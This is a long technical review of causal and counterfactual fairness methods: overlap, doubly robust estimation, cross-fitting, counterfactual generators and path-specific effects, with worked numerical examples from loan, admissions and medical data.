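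A common response is *trimming*, which drops everyone whose probability is too close to 0 or 1. In the example with 1,000 covariates, keeping only people with probabilities between 10% and 90% would leave 0.2% of the population. D'Amour and colleagues warn that trimming also generally changes what is being estimated, since the estimate describes only the people who remain. In a fairness audit, those would be people who are unusual for their own group, and an institution might treat them quite differently from the rest.

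Some assumptions make the problem milder. If group membership depends on only a few of the covariates, or on a hidden factor that the covariates reflect imperfectly, the groups need to overlap only on those covariates or that factor. If the attribute has the same effect on everyone, the analyst needs overlap for only part of the population and can extrapolate to the rest. But these assumptions may not hold, and a constant effect is implausible for an attribute like race or sex.

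Analysts include many covariates because a long list is less likely to miss a confounder. Wyss and colleagues give the example of donepezil, a dementia drug. An insurance claim for it can serve as a proxy for cognitive impairment that nobody recorded. Each added covariate can make the assumption of no hidden confounders more plausible but the assumption of overlap less plausible.

### Which quantities need overlap in which variables

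A long record doesn't threaten every causal quantity equally. The average total effect of the attribute requires overlap only in the confounders, Z. If Z includes all confounders, the effect is the average over the population of

E[Y | A = 1, Z] − E[Y | A = 0, Z],

which doesn't involve the mediators. In Kashyap and colleagues' heart attack study, where Z is only race and the frequency of contact with the health system, an analyst could find both men and women at most combinations of the two, however long their medical records are.

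Direct effects are more demanding. The *natural direct effect* is the average change in outcome when the attribute changes but the mediators keep the values they would have had without the change. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) defines it, in the notation used here, as

E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)],

where W(0) is the value the mediators would take if A were 0. No member of either group shows what Y(1, W(0)) would be. If there are no hidden confounders, the analyst can estimate its average by taking the mediators found in group 0 and asking what outcomes members of group 1 with the same mediators and confounders had. So there have to be such members. In the heart attack study, this means overlap in all 768 mediators as well as the confounders. The *natural indirect effect*, which travels through the mediators, is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, W(0))]. It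 contains the same term and has the same requirement.

To check counterfactual fairness for an individual, an auditor also has to evaluate the predictor at that person's counterfactual covariates. A trained model returns a number for any input, even though its training data may contain no one similar. With 10 independent standard normal covariates and 10,000 people in the training data, the person most similar to a typical individual is about 1.4 standard deviations away, while a randomly chosen person is about 4.5 away. With 100 covariates, these distances are about 11 and 14, so the closest match is hardly more similar than a randomly chosen person, and the prediction depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

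This applies even when the auditor has the right counterfactual. An auditor who changes only the group entry in a record may also create combinations that never occur, such as a man with a history of pregnancy.

### Doubly robust estimation

For averages, statisticians have a partial remedy. Suppose an analyst wants the average outcome if everyone belonged to group 1. An outcome model, m(Z), predicts the outcome of a member of group 1 from the confounders. A membership model, g(Z), gives the probability of belonging to group 1. A *doubly robust estimator* uses both, and stays consistent if either one is correct. Its best-known form, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), is the average over everyone of

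m(Z) + A × (Y − m(Z)) / g(Z).

The second term uses the prediction errors among actual members of group 1 to correct the outcome model.

Suppose half the people with a given Z belong to group 1. The true average outcome for that half is 0.40, but the outcome model predicts 0.30. If g is correctly 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.10, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.40. If instead the outcome model is correct, its prediction errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero, even if g is wrong.

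When both models are wrong, the error that remains is the product of their errors. With a prediction of 0.30 and g = 0.625, the correction is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.625 = 0.08, which leaves an error of 0.02. This is the outcome model's error of 0.10 times 20%, because the weight is 20% too small.

For confidence intervals to be trustworthy, the product of the two models' errors must therefore shrink faster than 1/√n (Karim and Fu, 2026, *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*). With 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01, so if the two errors are similar, each should be well below 0.1. This is a much weaker requirement than each error being well below 0.01.

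Doubly robust estimation generally needs the product of two estimation errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and this can still be too demanding with many covariates. If an analyst assumes only that the functions being estimated are smooth, in the sense of having two well-behaved derivatives, the error of the best general method with d covariates shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)). The product of two such errors shrinks fast enough only when d is less than 4. With four or more covariates, the analyst has to assume something else, such as that only a few of them matter or that their effects add up. Kashyap and colleagues found in synthetic data that doubly robust estimation alone left large errors in direct and indirect effects with 500 or more features.

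Double robustness also protects less than its name suggests. Ellul, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Machine Learning Methods and Use of Cross-Fitting* that the estimate approaches the truth if either model is correct, but that with machine learning the standard error is valid only if both models approach the truth.

### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can memorise part of its training data. Its prediction errors for the people in that data are then too small, and so are the correction and the standard error based on them. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by using each model to make predictions only for people who were not in its training data. With 3,000 people and five folds, the analyst fits both models on 2,400 people, applies them to the other 600, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once.

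Ellul and colleagues tested how much this helps when there are many confounders. They based their simulations on an Australian study of whether inflammation at age one stiffens children's arteries by age four, which had complete data on 252 children and up to 87 potential confounders. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 20 scenarios, which had 14 or 87 confounders, between 200 and 2,000 people, and simple or complicated relationships between the variables.

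They compared AIPW with *targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (TMLE), another doubly robust method, which adjusts the outcome model's predictions before averaging them and so keeps the estimate within the possible range. Cross-fitting made little difference to the bias of either method, but it made the standard errors more accurate and brought *coverage*, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect, closer to 95%. The number of folds (two, five or ten) mattered little.

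With 87 confounders and cross-fitting, confidence interval coverage moved further from 95% as the sample grew, even though the bias fell. Ellul and colleagues suggest that their software tended to select simple models in small samples, which dropped many covariates. In larger samples it kept more of them, and the estimated probabilities of high inflammation came closer to zero. If they are right, poor overlap was again the problem, and it was hidden in small samples only because the models left confounders out.

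AIPW also failed outright in a few datasets. In one scenario with 14 confounders, the average reported standard error was wrong by 87.5%, but by only 4.5% after the researchers removed two of the 2,000 datasets. In the real data, one version of AIPW estimated that high inflammation changes arterial stiffness by −3.7 standard deviations, with an interval from −17.2 to 9.8, while the other estimates were small. An analyst who had run only that version could still have seen from the wide interval that the estimate was unreliable.

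Karim and Fu show that confidence intervals can be unreliable without cross-fitting. They simulated 2,500 datasets of 3,000 people and fitted both the membership model and the outcome model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When the membership model made predictions for its own training data, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 12 to 48% of the time. This coverage was worst when only the outcome model was cross-fitted, which is roughly what one software package does under a default setting. Cross-fitting both models raised coverage to between 91 and 100%, which means some intervals were too wide.

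Cross-fitting did not solve the problem of poor overlap. In another simulation, the researchers used simpler models but made group membership easier to predict, so that about 11% of the estimated probabilities were below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Coverage was about 91% for AIPW and between 66% and 81% for TMLE. Cross-fitting the membership model as well as the outcome model raised TMLE's coverage only from 78.6% to 78.9%. Ellul and colleagues had slightly preferred TMLE because it was more stable, but AIPW had better coverage in this simulation, so neither method is a safe default when overlap is poor.

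Karim and Fu's other example uses data from an American job-training programme and has only eight covariates. They compared participants with people from a national survey, about 90% of whom had an estimated probability below 1% of being in the programme. With the same underlying models, their estimate of how much training raised employment was about 7 percentage points using TMLE and 1 point using AIPW.

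Analysts often *truncate* such probabilities, replacing any below a fixed minimum with that minimum. Raising the minimum from 0.4% to 5% lowered the TMLE estimate from 9.0 to 6.3 points and cut its standard error by more than three-quarters. The standard error fell because the analyst had limited the largest weights, not because the data had become more informative, and the confidence interval doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the chosen minimum.

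### Errors in one person's counterfactual

A doubly robust estimator uses the observed outcomes of other people to correct an estimated average. An individual's counterfactual can't be corrected this way because nobody observes it, so errors in the estimated covariates carry over uncorrected into the person's counterfactual score.

Even after an analyst has settled on one of the many possible counterfactuals, for instance by assuming that people keep their rank, calculating it requires the distribution of each covariate given the attribute and the preceding covariates. Estimating a distribution takes much more data than estimating an average. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many people, while halving the error of a smooth density in d dimensions, without further assumptions, takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as many, which is about 6 for one covariate, 128 for ten, and 4.5 × 10¹⁵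 for a hundred. Methods that do better rely on the data having a simpler structure.

How much these errors matter depends on whether they cancel. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d independent covariates, each with variance 1 and weight 1/√d, so that the score also has variance 1, and every counterfactual covariate is wrong by 0.1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the score is typically wrong by only 0.1, however many covariates there are. If the errors all have the same sign, the score is wrong by 0.1√d, which is 0.3 with 10 covariates, 1 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

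Errors can easily fall in the same direction, because many methods for high-dimensional data, such as the LASSO, shrink estimated coefficients towards zero to keep them stable. Suppose belonging to group 1 raises each of 100 covariates by 0.2, but the method estimates 0.1. If changing a person's group would change the score by 2, the auditor would report a change of 1. A designer who used the same estimates to remove the attribute's influence from the covariates would leave half of it in.

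Errors also grow when covariates affect each other, as successive entries in a medical record do. Suppose group membership raises a measurement by 0.1 at every visit, and 0.9 of any difference carries over to the next visit. The gap between the actual and counterfactual measurements approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If the analyst estimates the carryover as 0.95, the gap approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2. After about a hundred visits, an error of 0.05 in one coefficient doubles the estimated effect of group membership on the measurement.

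## Generating counterfactual versions of people with learned models

Instead of writing an equation for every covariate, an analyst can train a model to produce a person's whole record as it would look in the other group. Most methods of this kind follow the same plan. A *generator* takes a record x and its group a, and returns a counterfactual record x′ for group a′. The analyst then trains a predictor to treat x and x′ alike, in one of these ways:

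- *Augmentation* adds the generated records to the training data.
- A *penalty* during training discourages the predictor from giving x and x′ different predictions.
- A *symmetric input*, such as the average of x and x′, stays the same if the two records swap places.

For the loan applicant who earns 45 and would have earned 55 in the other group, the average of the two incomes is 50 whichever group is the actual one. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only the background variables U and symmetric inputs like this average, which don't change when the actual and counterfactual values are swapped. The proof takes the causal model as given. If that model also recovers U exactly, the average adds no information, since it equals 45 + U under the income equation. The average can help only when U is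 poorly estimated or the predictor is too simple to use U fully.

### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

A *variational autoencoder* has two neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a probability distribution over a short list of latent numbers, which stand in for U. The decoder takes a draw from this distribution, together with the person's group, and rebuilds the record. To generate a counterfactual, the analyst encodes the person's record, keeps the latent numbers and gives the decoder the other group. These steps are the usual abduction, action and prediction, with networks in place of equations.

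The analyst still has to specify which covariates the protected attribute affects. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang used census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They treated sex as the protected attribute and assumed that it affects type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, household relationship and working hours, but not age, race or native country. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction when a person's sex changes.

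| Predictor | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Augmentation | 80.5% | 0.185 |
| Penalty | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| Average of both records, plus U | 79.3% | 0.016 |
| U and unaffected covariates only | 78.6% | 0 |

Augmentation helped little here, and in one test on the law school data it raised unfairness from 0.135 to 0.234. The averaging method's unfairness is small but not zero, despite the theorem. This is probably because the networks aren't exactly reversible, so switching a person's group and then switching it back doesn't return the original record.

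The latent numbers can also contain information about the original group. Dahal and Kacker (2026) argue in *TabChange* that this makes autoencoders change records more than necessary, because the decoder receives the new group along with leftover information about the old one. They remove this information with *adversarial training*, in which a third network learns to predict the attribute from the latent numbers while they train the encoder to make those predictions fail.

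TabChange takes this step only if the attribute's *mutual information* with another column, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, exceeds 0.1. Otherwise it changes only the attribute's own entry. This rule can miss weak relationships that add up. A covariate whose average differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two equally sized groups has mutual information of only about 0.005 with the group. A hundred independent covariates like this together usually reveal a person's group, but TabChange would leave all of them unchanged.

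### Transport maps

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, replace the causal model with a matching between two groups. Their method takes the covariates of both groups and produces a *coupling*, which pairs each member of one group with one or more records from the other so that the paired records reproduce the other group's distribution.

Infinitely many couplings can meet this requirement. One pairs each person with a random member of the other group. De Lara and colleagues reject this coupling because the counterfactual would then be unrelated to the person. They prefer optimal transport, which picks the coupling with the least total squared distance between paired records.

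A map from men to women was applied to the height and weight of 260 women and 247 men. It matched a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Changing only his recorded sex would have produced a woman of 190 cm, a very rare height for women.

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the true counterfactuals under some causal models, including the common linear ones with additive errors. In those models, changing the group shifts everyone by the same amount, and optimal transport finds the same shift because it matches the two groups with the least total movement. On the law school data, with only GPA and test score as covariates, transport and a linear causal model gave similar counterfactuals, but the linear model gave some students a GPA above the maximum of 4.0. Transport avoided such values but matched unusual students poorly, probably because there were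 few others like them.

Using the other group's actual distribution as the target assumes that nothing confounds the attribute and the covariates. The loan example violates this assumption because group 1 is younger. If incomes have the same spread in both groups, transport adds the whole gap of 14, instead of 10, to the applicant's income.

Transport also depends on distances between records, which become less informative as the number of covariates grows, so even the best match may have little in common with the person.

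### Auxiliary variables

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, change the causal graph by removing the arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome and adding a hidden *auxiliary variable* that causes both. They motivate this by noting that where people live can help predict their race. Their method estimates the auxiliary variable from the covariates, the attribute and the outcome. It also estimates a second hidden variable that depends on the outcome, and penalizes differences between the two. A larger penalty makes the predictions fairer but less accurate.

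This relies on the same loophole as predicting from a mother's race. Kusner and colleagues would normally close it by also protecting the causes of a protected attribute. The auxiliary variable could be a proxy for race that counts as safe under the graph.

Tian and colleagues tested the method with race as the protected attribute, using two covariates from the law school data and five from Adult. They also report the results of a constant guess, which Kusner and colleagues did not include in their law school comparison.

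| Predictor | Law school error | Adult accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.940 | 72.4% |
| All inputs | 0.883 | 79.1% |
| Latent knowledge only | 0.904 | 72.7% |
| With auxiliary variable | 0.902 | 74.8% |

On the law school data, both fair predictors keep roughly two-thirds of the full model's improvement over a constant guess. On Adult, the predictor that uses the auxiliary variable keeps about a third, and the one that uses only latent knowledge keeps almost none.

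### The best fair predictor and its price

A designer who already has an accurate but unfair model may not need to retrain it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, run the model on both versions of the person and combine the results:

Ŷ = P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) φ(x′, a′),

where φ is the existing model. Suppose that 30% of applicants belong to group 1, and that the model gives an applicant from this group a 0.7 chance of repaying, but would give the same person 0.9 in group 0. The combined prediction is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84. Someone in group 0 with the same background also gets 0.84.

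With correct counterfactuals, this makes any model fair. If φ is the most accurate model possible, the result is also the most accurate fair predictor, provided that U is independent of A and that a person's record and group determine U exactly. For squared error, the reasoning is as follows:

1. A fair predictor must give the same prediction to everyone with the same U.
2. The single number with the smallest squared error for these people is their average outcome.
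3. Because U is independent of A, these people are divided between the groups in the same proportions as the population. Their average outcome is therefore the weighted average in the formula.

The price of fairness is the increase in squared error compared with φ:

Var(A) × E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²],

where m₁(U) and m₀(U) are the expected outcomes in groups 1 and 0 for people with background U. If the gap is 0.2 for everyone in the loan example, the price is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.0084. No counterfactually fair predictor can pay less. The price is zero if the attribute makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same background, as in the example of the insurer and the red cars.

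Zhou and colleagues also work out what happens when the counterfactuals are wrong. Suppose that every generated record is within a distance ε of the true counterfactual, and that φ changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The average change in a person's prediction when their group changes is then at most Lε. The squared error rises above that of the best fair predictor by at most

Var(A) × (L²ε² + 2LεD),

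where D is the average absolute gap between m₁(U) and m₀(U).

This is reassuring only if ε, the error in the whole record, is small. If each of d covariates is wrong by 0.1, ε is 0.1√d, which is about 0.3 for 10 covariates and 2.8 for 768. Nobody can check the true value of ε either, because different causal models can fit the data equally well and still give counterfactuals that differ by much more than these amounts.

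A generated record may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest training φ on the generated records as well, each labelled with the person's actual outcome. In a simulation based on the law school data, with gender as the protected attribute, this version was more accurate than two earlier methods at the same level of unfairness.

### Pre-training on synthetic causal models

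FairPFN doesn't require the user to supply a causal graph or generate any counterfactuals. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on about 1.5 million synthetic causal mechanisms. For each one, they did the following:

1. Build a random neural network with few connections and treat it as a structural causal model. One of its inputs is a protected attribute with two values.
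2. Run the network to produce a table of people's attributes, covariates and outcomes.
3. Cut the attribute's outgoing arrows and run the network again with the same background variables, which gives each person a fair outcome.
4. Show the transformer part of the original table, and train it to predict the fair outcomes of the remaining people.

A user gives the trained model a table of real data, marks the protected column and gets predictions for new people without further training. These predictions approximate an average over many possible causal models. Each causal model is weighted by how well it fits the table and how common it was among the synthetic mechanisms. If two causal models fit the table equally well, their relative weights depend only on the choice of synthetic mechanisms.

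The training also assumes that nothing confounds the protected attribute. When Robertson and colleagues violated this assumption, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier.

The method was tested on 600 synthetic datasets with between 100 and 10,000 records. In 40% of them, none of the alternatives offered a better combination of fairness and accuracy, even though some had access to the true causal quantities. The protected attribute's remaining average effect was usually within 0.2 of zero, and the largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 records. Accuracy fell as the causal graphs became more complex.

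On the law school and Adult data, the protected attribute's average effect on predictions was below 0.01, but individual predictions changed by up to nearly 0.05 for law school and 0.2 for Adult. These figures depend on causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues assumed for the test. FairPFN handles only one protected attribute at a time. When that attribute was race in the law school data, the predictions became more strongly correlated with sex.

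### Activation steering

Another approach changes a model's internal calculations while it makes predictions. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, applied it to TabPFN, a transformer that other researchers had pre-trained on synthetic tables to make ordinary predictions. The method has four steps:

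1. Create pairs of records for the same person with different races. One version changes only the entry for race. The other asks a language model to rewrite whatever else it judges race to affect.
2. Switch off each layer of the transformer in turn to find the one that contributes most to the difference in predictions within pairs.
3. Subtract that layer's *activations*, the numbers it computes, for the counterfactual record from those for the actual record. The result is a *steering vector*.
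4. Add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations whenever the model makes a prediction.

They used two datasets. One covers 1,686 young children and has seven yes-or-no predictors of urinary tract infection, including race. The other is the COMPAS data, which covers 6,172 defendants and has six features, including race. They also tested whether a vector from one dataset would work on the other. The table gives the change in unfairness, measured as the average difference in predicted probability within pairs.

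| Source of the steering vector | Tested on infection data | Tested on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Infection data, race entry changed | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS, race entry changed | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| Infection data, language model | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | −0.046 |

Unfairness fell in seven of the eight tests but rose sharply in the other. The vectors based on changing only race reduced accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, and those based on the language model by at most 2 points. The most influential layer accounted for only 1.6% of the difference within pairs, which is weak evidence that the model represents race there.

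The results also depend on how the language model represents race. Anderson and colleagues prompted it to propose minimal changes and avoid stereotypical effects. They then discarded 32% of its records for the infection data and 23% for COMPAS because they conflicted with a causal graph estimated by an algorithm. Small measured effects may therefore partly reflect the instructions. Most of the improvement was in the direct effect of race, while its effect through other features stayed the same or rose slightly in several tests.

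### Generating a whole history

When a system makes repeated decisions, a generator must produce a counterfactual history in which each step builds on the one before. Zhang and colleagues tested their rank-preserving method in simulations with known counterfactuals, using training data from 100 to 2,000 people who each received 20 decisions. Unfairness fell as the training sample grew, and their method was less unfair than every other method except choosing at random. The fairer decisions brought a lower total reward. Two methods that treat every step separately were less fair because they ignore how differences carry over from one step to the next.

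These two methods also did poorly on the records from the PowerED opioid trial. Zhang and colleagues estimate that both would change 20% of decisions if a patient's ethnicity were different, compared with 17% for a rule that leaves ethnicity out. For sex, the figures were 14% and 6%. Using a poor generator can apparently make decisions depend more on these attributes than using no generator.

### How few covariates the tests use

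Most tests of these methods on tabular data use very short records.

| Study | Data | Covariates besides the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Synthetic | 1 |
| De Lara and colleagues | Law school, body measurements | 2 in each |
| Zhang and colleagues | PowerED | 2 per week |
| Robertson and colleagues | Law school | 3 |
| Tian and colleagues | Law school, Adult | 2 and 5 |
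| Anderson and colleagues | COMPAS, infection data | 5 and 6 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Law school, Adult | 3 and 9 |

Dahal and Kacker used seven datasets with 7 to 20 columns each, far fewer than the 768 numbers per patient in Kashyap and colleagues' heart attack study. Good results with two test scores are little evidence that a generator can produce a believable medical history. Tian and colleagues leave high-dimensional data to future work.

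### How wrong counterfactuals can score well

To measure counterfactual unfairness, a researcher has to compare predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records, but real data contain only the actual one. In a simulation, the equations generate both. However, those equations usually satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested, so testing on simulated data can't show what happens when the assumptions are false.

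Zhou et al. and Tian et al. fit a generator to real data and treat its output as the true population. This makes the distribution of their simulated records more realistic, but the "true" counterfactuals still come from the generator. Other researchers, including Zhang et al. with the PowerED data, measure unfairness on real records using counterfactuals produced by the method being tested.

The loan example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a lender scores people by the average of their actual and generated incomes. The generator adds a fixed amount to incomes in group 1 and subtracts it from incomes in group 0. The correct amount is 10, so the applicant, who earns 45 in group 1, would truly have earned 55 in group 0.

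| Amount the generator adds | Score in group 1 | True score in group 0 | True unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 14 | 52 | 48 | 4 |

If the lender tests each score with the generator used to compute it, the measured unfairness is zero in every row. With the generator that adds 5, for example, the applicant's counterfactual income is 50. For someone in group 0 who earns 50, the generator returns 45, so the average is again 47.5. The lender would conclude that the score is fair, even though it still contains half of the attribute's effect on income.

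The generator that adds 14 has the opposite fault. It erases legitimate information by removing the effect of group 1's younger age along with the effect of belonging to group 1. Adversarial training can do the same, because it removes everything in the latent numbers that helps identify the group, whether or not the attribute caused it.

Checking whether the generated records look realistic isn't enough to identify the right generator. In the loan example, adding 14 is the only option in the table that reproduces group 0's average income, so someone using this check would choose a wrong generator over the right one. Pairing everyone with a random member of the other group would also pass the check, even though it discards everything about the person.

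Rewarding small changes causes a different problem. Dahal and Kacker count a generated record as valid if it satisfies patterns found in the data and no competing method produces one closer to the original. On COMPAS, changing only the race entry produced a valid record for 100% of people. Other methods could hardly produce a closer record, since they all have to change that entry too. But if race affects the number of prior charges, these records leave out that effect. A model that ignores the race entry would then pass a fairness test based on them, however much it relied on prior charges.

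Some fairness scores compare distributions of predictions rather than each individual's predictions. Tian and colleagues, for example, compare the distribution of everyone's predictions under one race with the distribution under another, so an increase for one person can cancel out a decrease for someone else.

An auditor can learn more by testing a predictor with a generator that its designer didn't use. In the loan example, testing with a generator that adds 10 would reveal the remaining unfairness of 5 in the score built with the generator that adds 5. In practice, the auditor wouldn't know which generator was right. Agreement between generators would also prove little if both relied on the same false assumption, such as that the groups do not differ in age.

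## Fairness defined on causal pathways

In the Berkeley graduate admissions of 1973, sex influenced which department people applied to, and the department influenced whether they got in. Under counterfactual fairness, that whole chain is unfair. By this standard, if a woman would have applied to a less selective department as a man, and would have got in, her rejection was unfair even if the committee ignored her sex. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) disagree in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, because they don't regard the effect of sex through choice of department as unfair. They want a criterion that blocks a sensitive attribute's influence only along unfair causal pathways.

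The size of the gap between groups can't show which pathway produced it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two simplified models of Berkeley admissions, where A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. In both models, 50% of women and 70% of men apply to science departments, and the rest apply to the arts.

- In the *department model*, science admits 80% of applicants and the arts admit 10%, whatever the applicant's sex.
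- In the *sex model*, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women.

In the department model, the university admits 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of men and 45% of women. The gap is 14 percentage points, the same as in the sex model and in the real data. A test of demographic parity would therefore give the same result for both universities, although only one of them discriminates by sex within departments. Pathway measures can distinguish them because they use admission rates by department.

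### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) starts from an American court's definition of employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For a woman, this means changing her sex in the employer's decision while keeping the qualifications she has as a woman. This gives the mixed outcome Y(1, W(0)) that appears in the natural direct effect.

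No person is ever in this mixed state, but Nabi and Shpitser illustrate it with smoking, which delivers both nicotine and smoke. Someone who wears a nicotine patch gets a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke, so the patch changes only one of the two pathways.

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the average of this mixed outcome minus the average of Y(0), and the natural indirect effect is the average of Y(1) minus the average of the mixed outcome. The two add up to the total effect, and adding the spurious effect gives the observed gap.

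Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the terms of the indirect effect in the opposite order, as do Kashyap and colleagues. In their papers, the total effect is therefore the direct effect minus the indirect effect, and a positive indirect effect has the opposite meaning.

A linear example shows the calculation. Let

W = 3A + e and Y = 2A + 0.5W,

where e is a background term that averages 0 in both groups.

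1. With A = 0 everywhere, W averages 0 and Y averages 0.
2. With A = 1 in the equation for Y only, W still averages 0, so Y averages 2. The direct effect is 2.
3. With A = 1 in both equations, W averages 3 and Y averages 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The indirect effect is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the total effect is 3.5.

Now suppose that members of group 1 are two years older on average, but not because of the attribute, and that each year of age adds 0.25 to Y. The observed gap becomes 4, of which 0.5 is spurious.

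### Computing the direct effect from records

Under certain assumptions, an analyst can compute the direct effect from ordinary records with the formula

NDE = Σ (E[Y | A = 1, w, z] − E[Y | A = 0, w, z]) × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z),

with the sum running over all values of the mediators w and confounders z. For admissions, it compares men's and women's admission rates in each department, then averages the differences according to where women apply.

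Consider an invented university with two departments and no confounders.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Share of men who apply there | Share of women who apply there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 62% | 82% | 40% | 10% |
| Literature | 24% | 22% | 60% | 90% |

Overall, the university admits 39.2% of men and 28% of women, a gap of 11.2 points. The direct effect of being a man is 0.1 × (62 − 82) + 0.9 × (24 − 22) = −0.2 points, so the indirect effect is 11.4 points, slightly more than the gap.

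The analyst could also have averaged over the departments that men choose. The direct effect is then 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 2 = −6.8 points, and the indirect effect is 18. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effect of sex on admission varies by department, and each calculation weights the departments by a different group's applications. An auditor has to say which group is the baseline, since in this example the choice determines whether the university appears neutral or biased in favour of women.

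A *controlled direct effect* avoids the choice by fixing the mediator at one value for everyone. Here the effect is −20 points for engineering and 2 points for literature. Listing an effect for each value is practical with two departments, but a medical record has far too many possible values.

### Effects along longer pathways

An indirect effect can combine fair and unfair pathways. Nabi and Shpitser describe an agency that hires construction workers. An applicant's sex may influence hiring directly, and also indirectly through the number of children the applicant has (W₁) and a test of physical strength (W₂). They think that the test is a reasonable requirement for this job but that the agency should not penalise women for having children.

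A *path-specific effect* isolates the chosen routes. Every variable on those routes responds as if A were 1, and every other route carries the value A = 0. The effect through the strength test alone is

E[Y(0, W₁(0), W₂(1, W₁(0)))] − E[Y(0)].

The innermost terms are needed because the number of children may affect the test result. The test has to respond to A = 1 directly, but to the number of children the person would have if A were 0. To estimate the first average, the analyst draws a number of children from group 0, draws a test result from members of group 1 with that number of children, and looks up how often the agency hires members of group 0 with that number of children and that test result. If there are confounders, the analyst does each step among people with the same Z.

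*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) generalises this to any collection of paths. It defines the unfair effect as the average change in outcome when the attribute changes along every path listed as unfair.

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths. If A raises W₁ by 3, each unit of W₁ raises W₂ by 2, and each unit of W₂ raises Y by 0.5, then the path through both mediators contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.

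### Grouping variables in the standard fairness model

With hundreds of covariates, drawing a full causal graph is impractical. In Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model*, the analyst only has to sort the variables into four groups: the attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. The attribute may affect the mediators but not the confounders, though it may share a common cause with them. The confounders may affect the mediators, and both may affect the outcome.

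For the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida, Z contains age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The analyst doesn't need to know whether juvenile offences affect later charges or how age and sex are related.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside Z and inside W make no difference to the natural effects. The formula for the direct effect shows why, since it uses the distribution of the whole list of mediators in group 0 and the average outcome for each list. Both can be calculated from the records without knowing which mediators cause which. An analyst with 768 mediators therefore doesn't have to decide, for each of 294,528 pairs, whether one causes the other.

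This greatly reduces the causal knowledge an analyst needs, which is why Kashyap and colleagues chose the model for hospital records. But grouping gives only the combined effect through all the mediators, so an analyst who considers some of them fair and others unfair still needs to know about the arrows inside W. Sorting the variables into groups also requires causal knowledge. In the heart attack study, Kashyap and colleagues treat how often patients have contact with the health system as a confounder, partly because it reflects unrecorded social conditions. If sex itself affects how often people see a doctor, this variable is a mediator, and the model would count part of the indirect effect as spurious.

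### What the formulas assume

The formula for the direct effect requires that no hidden variable affects both the mediators and the outcome. In the linear example, the data fit Y = 2A + 0.5W exactly. Suppose instead that the mediator has no effect at all, and that e is a hidden cause of both W and Y:

W = 3A + e and Y = 3.5A + 0.5e.

Since e = W − 3A, the second equation gives Y = 3.5A + 0.5(W − 3A) = 2A + 0.5W, the same equation the analyst saw before. The records are identical, but the direct effect is now 3.5 and the indirect effect is 0. An experiment that assigned the attribute at random would find a total effect of 3.5 in both cases, but it would not show how much of it is direct and how much is indirect.

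When hidden confounding makes the unfair effect impossible to identify, Nabi and Shpitser suggest three remedies. The analyst can measure the hidden variable or a good proxy for it. Failing that, the analyst can limit a broader, identifiable effect that includes the unfair paths, although this works only if the paths don't cancel each other out. As a last resort, the analyst can compute bounds on the unfair effect. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, because a correction based on a graph the analyst believes to be false is unlikely to make real decisions fair.

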